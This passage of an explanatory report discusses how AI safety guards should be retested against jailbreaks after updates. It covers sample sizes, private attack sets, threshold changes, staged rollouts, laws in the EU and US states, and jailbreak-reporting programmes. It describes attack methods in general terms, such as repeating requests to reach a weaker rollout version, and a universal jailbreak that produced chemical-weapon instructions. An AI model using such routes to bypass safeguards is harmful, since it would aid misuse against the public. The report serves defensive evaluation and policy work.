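The usual choices are a 5% significance level, which means a false alarm in one of 20 comparisons where nothing has changed, and 80% power, which means detecting a real change four times in five. For these, $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$. To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, testers need

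$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.0099 + 0.0196)}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

attempts per version. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, they need about 23,500. Automated attacks can reach such numbers, but human red teams can't.

Running the same attacks on both versions can reduce the number of attacks needed. If every attack that beat the old version also beats the new one, and another 1% of attacks now succeed, about 780 attacks are enough. Six attacks that beat only the new version, with none that beat only the old one, would be statistically significant, because a fair coin lands the same way six times in a row only about 3% of the time. But if the two versions fail on unrelated attacks, running the same attacks on both doesn't reduce the number, and testers still need about 2,300.

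These figures assume that the attempts are independent. If the 2,300 attempts are 100 ideas in 23 wordings each, and the results for wordings of the same idea have a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to only about 430 independent attempts.

Operators also shouldn't treat "no significant difference" as proof that an update is safe. It is better to decide beforehand how large a rise would be unacceptable and then check whether the test rules it out. An approximate 95% upper limit on the rise in attack success is

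$$\frac{b-c}{n} + 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

If 300 attacks are rerun after an update, and two that used to fail now succeed while one that used to succeed now fails, McNemar's test shows no significant change. But the attack success rate could still have risen by as much as 1.3 percentage points. If it was 1% before the update, it could have more than doubled. With 2,000 attacks, of which ten newly succeed and eight newly fail, the upper limit on the rise is about 0.45 points.

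### Why the attacks have to stay private and change

Reusing a set of attacks gradually makes it a less reliable test, even if nobody publishes it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 private attacks beat a guard. The developers train the next version on those 50, and only five still beat it. The success rate on this set has fallen from 5% to 0.5%, but new attacks of the same kind may still succeed 4% of the time. Some of this gap appears even if the developers see only the total score, because they tend to keep whichever version scores best on the set.

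A developer can avoid the problem by keeping two collections of attacks. The first contains every attack that has worked. Developers may train on it, since its only purpose is to check that earlier fixes still work. The second contains attacks the developers have never seen, and a separate team runs it and reports only the totals. If the developers need the details of an attack to fix a failure, the team moves that attack to the first collection and writes a replacement.

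Testers can check whether a private set of attacks is still useful by having the same people write new attacks under the same instructions and running both sets on the same version of the model. If 0.5% of the old attacks and 4% of the new ones succeed, the old set is no longer a useful test.

New attacks may be harder or easier than the ones they replace, so scores from different sets of attacks aren't comparable. To compare two versions of a model, testers have to run each new set on both. Outside testers often can't, because companies withdraw old models and rarely announce when they change a filter. Access to retired versions would help them a great deal.

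### Which updates need a full retest?

A full retest is necessary whenever the guard or the main model is retrained or compressed, or the main model is replaced. The experiments on fine-tuning and quantization found large losses that did not show up in ordinary quality scores. New languages, tools and document retrieval also require a full retest if they change what the guard has to read.

Some changes need less. If only a guard's threshold changes, testers can reuse the scores they saved for each attack. Raising the threshold from $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ lets through exactly those attacks with

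$$\tau_1 < s(x) \le \tau_2,$$

and lowering it can't let through any attack that the guard used to flag. A stricter threshold therefore mainly needs a new count of false positives, while a looser one also needs new adaptive attacks, because an attacker now has an easier target. An extra filter that can only block requests is also fairly safe to add. A filter placed in front of another to decide which requests the second one sees is different, because it can let an attack bypass a guard that would have caught it.

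Retesting everything after an update can take too long. People spent 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, and no company can repeat that for updates that come every few weeks. Delay can also do harm. If criminals are using a jailbreak and the patch is ready, another two weeks of testing lets them keep using it. That is a good reason to release an urgent patch after a replay and a short automated search, and to leave the human attacks until afterwards. The reason is weaker for updates meant to save money or reduce false positives, which can usually wait. If a model has a certificate, part of the old proof may be reusable.

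If the old and new guards usually agree on ordinary traffic, that doesn't justify skipping the attacks in the full retest. In the CIFAR-10 updates, testing on ordinary inputs revealed almost none of the lost robustness.

Small losses can also add up, so an operator should compare each version with the last one that passed a full retest, and not only with its predecessor, as Sangfor does. The operator can also limit the number of small updates between full retests.

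### Running old and new guards side by side

A new guard can first score live traffic while the old guard still makes the decisions. This is a good way to find false positives. If a service gets a million requests a day and the two guards disagree on 0.2% of them, reviewers have 2,000 cases a day to sample. But it measures robustness poorly, because perhaps ten of those million requests come from a skilled attacker, and nobody knows which ones they are.

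For a transition period, the operator can also block whatever either the old or the new guard flags. Every saved attack that the old guard stopped will still fail, and a new attack will have to fool both guards. Running both takes more computing power and can block more harmless requests. If each guard flags 0.5% of harmless requests, the pair will flag between 0.5% and 1%.

In a staged release, the new version first handles a small share of traffic. If the system sends a random 1% of requests to a new version that is weaker, an attacker who repeats a request 100 times has a 63% chance of reaching it at least once. Assigning each account to a single version prevents this, unless the attacker has many accounts. A small first stage limits the damage from a mistake, but it will receive so few attacks that a week without incidents is only weak evidence that the new version is robust.

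Rolling back to the old version works only if the operator has kept all the parts that belong together, such as a probe and the main model it was trained on. A rollback can also reopen the weakness that the update fixed, and more attackers may know about that weakness by then. Operators should decide in advance what would justify a rollback, for example one confirmed universal jailbreak for biological weapons.

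### Do the rules require a retest?

None of the main laws on AI models specifically requires a company to repeat adversarial testing of a safeguard after changing it. The table shows what does trigger a duty, and whether replacing a separate guard would trigger one if the main model stays the same.

| Rule | Date | Trigger | Replacing only the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | First set for August 2026; Commission proposed a delay | Substantial modification | Can trigger a new assessment if the guard is part of such a system |
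| EU code of practice | July 2025, voluntary | The case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds | Only if the change materially weakens that case |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | New or substantially modified frontier model | Probably nothing, unless the company's published framework changes |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California |
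| Illinois, SB 315 | 2027; audits from 2028 | Same as California, plus a yearly audit | Nothing immediate, but the audit may cover it |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal standard of adversarial robustness. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to perform consistently throughout their life and to resist manipulation, including by adversarial examples. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. These rules usually don't cover a guard on a general chatbot, because the chatbot is not a high-risk system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for most of them.

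General-purpose models have separate rules, and many large developers comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company applies the code. OpenAI will update its risk report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the model's risks. The framework's examples are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses that increase risk, and serious incidents. A much weaker guard would seem to qualify, but only after someone discovers the weakness.

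OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. A new guard doesn't change those capabilities, so it might not lead to an updated report. OpenAI also says it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for instance when it releases an updated model, but it doesn't commit to running them.

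The American laws apply mostly to the main model. California's covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Before releasing a new or "substantially modified" version of such a model, a developer must publish a transparency report. A developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law does not define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

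A separate guard is normally far too small to count as a frontier model, and replacing it doesn't change the main model's weights, so the law's plain wording doesn't require a new report. Retraining the main model's refusals does change the weights, but the developer decides whether the change is substantial. Two other provisions could still apply. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that replaced a guard and kept advertising the old one's test results might break that rule.

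New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. The amended act uses the same trigger, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same duty to explain when a modification requires disclosure. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A bank could therefore replace its own guard around a licensed chatbot without taking on any duty under this law.

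Illinois has similar reporting rules, summarised in Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and adds an independent audit. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, large developers will have to hire an auditor every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, if that is later. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. But the audit examines whether the company complied with the law's framework requirements, so it will cover a retest only if the company promised one in its framework. State agencies have no explicit right to see the unredacted audit report, according to DLA Piper (2026), although the company must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that.

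### What developers promise

Nine of the 12 company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) address how often to evaluate a model. These policies are mainly about dangerous capabilities, and evaluations scheduled around a model's growing capabilities can miss a guard that has become weaker.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) is the most detailed recent account. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff and public release, and it reviews the safety of both the model and its safeguards before each new stage. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company retests the robustness of its most advanced models before public release, using an internal system that tries attacks automatically. Outside testers also examine the most capable models. During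 staff use, the classifiers against cyber and biological misuse already run in the configuration planned for the public, so OpenAI can find faults in the whole system before outsiders can use it.

This is close to a full retest for a new model. But the review is triggered when a model moves to the next stage, so a new classifier for a model already on the market doesn't trigger it. OpenAI may well test such changes carefully, but the review rule doesn't require it to.

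Safety cases could eventually close this gap. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, and the aviation and nuclear industries already use them. If one of its premises is that a guard stops nearly all known jailbreaks, a developer who replaces the guard needs new evidence for that premise. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, describes such cases as an "aspirational north star". Its guidelines are about continuing large training runs, so they don't apply to an update to a guard alone either.

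### Towards a common standard

In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, proposed a more uniform approach for one area of risk. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations:

- Developers should report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, together with false positive rates.
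- They should report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
- They should assess each major deployment configuration separately, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.
- They should specify how safeguards must become stronger as a model gives more help with biology, even before it reaches the next official risk tier.
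- They should report how they reassess and update safeguards after new findings.
- They should offer vetted researchers special access as models become more useful to science.
- If that access comes with looser restrictions on the model, they should add other forms of oversight.

The third recommendation would make it much harder for a company to apply one good score to every version of a product. The fifth comes closest to requiring retests, but an update is not itself a finding, so a standard based on this recommendation should name updates as a separate trigger for retesting. GovAI also acknowledges that evaluators currently concentrate on the model and neglect other layers, such as account checks and monitoring after release. It outlines "safeguard levels" that would combine results from all the layers and show which kinds of attacker a system can withstand.

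FAR.AI has set a simpler requirement, which Timm and colleagues call a minimal standard. Developers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a designated set of easily available jailbreaks for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Several frontier models did not meet it in 2026. Because the set is fixed, a developer could test against it after every update, but passing would provide no evidence about other attacks.

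### Why developers keep test details private

Developers have good reasons not to publish the attacks themselves. A prompt that still works would help criminals, and a published prompt soon ends up in training data. California's law allows developers to redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

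These reasons apply much more to prompts and harmful answers than to counts. A company could publish how many attacks it ran on both versions, how many it lost and gained, the false positive rates and the attackers' budget without helping anyone repeat an attack. Detailed counts might show attackers which category is weakest, so a company may reasonably delay publishing those until it has fixed the problem. Companies probably also want to avoid commercial embarrassment, which is a weaker reason.

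### Reporting jailbreaks

A replay can include only the attacks that developers know about, and many of those come from outsiders. In AI Frontiers in August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the safety organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, argued that outsiders often have no good way to report the attacks they find. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only if the finder has been accepted into their programmes and has signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit, and researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

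Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers to receive jailbreak reports through the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, as Peng and colleagues did in their patching experiment. Nobody attacked the patched guard in that experiment, so Google may be right that lasting repairs take long-term work. But a feedback button that leaves no room to describe the method is of little use even for a temporary repair.

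Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from accepting reports, because a record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. California's law does not necessarily require a developer to tell the state about such a discovery, because a jailbreak counts as a critical safety incident mainly if serious harm follows. In its November policy, OpenAI goes further, promising to investigate any breach of its safeguards, whether or not it caused harm, and to disclose it where possible and appropriate.

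Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to make four changes now:

- limit non-disclosure agreements to prompts and harmful outputs, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix, and allow reports to governments and to other affected companies;
- publish the criteria for a severe jailbreak, drawing on standards such as *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals in biology, and let researchers appeal to an independent expert;
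- accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm;
- regularly share jailbreaks and defences with one another.

Later, they would like an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by one standard, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies, and arrange publication after a limited period. It would also pay researchers from a fund that the companies finance, and publish how often jailbreaks occur and how long each company takes to fix them. They would base it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers at several American universities released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems to that center.

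Both authors find jailbreaks professionally and have been disadvantaged by these arrangements, so companies might describe the same exchanges differently. A clearinghouse would also attract thieves, because it would hold working attacks on many companies' models at once. But under the present system, if a jailbreak works on several companies' models and only one of them hears about it, the others can't include it in the attacks they replay after an update.

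The proposed statistics would record how long a company took to fix a jailbreak, but a later update could undo the fix without changing that figure. To address this, the clearinghouse could rerun old jailbreaks on each new version a company releases and publish how many work again.
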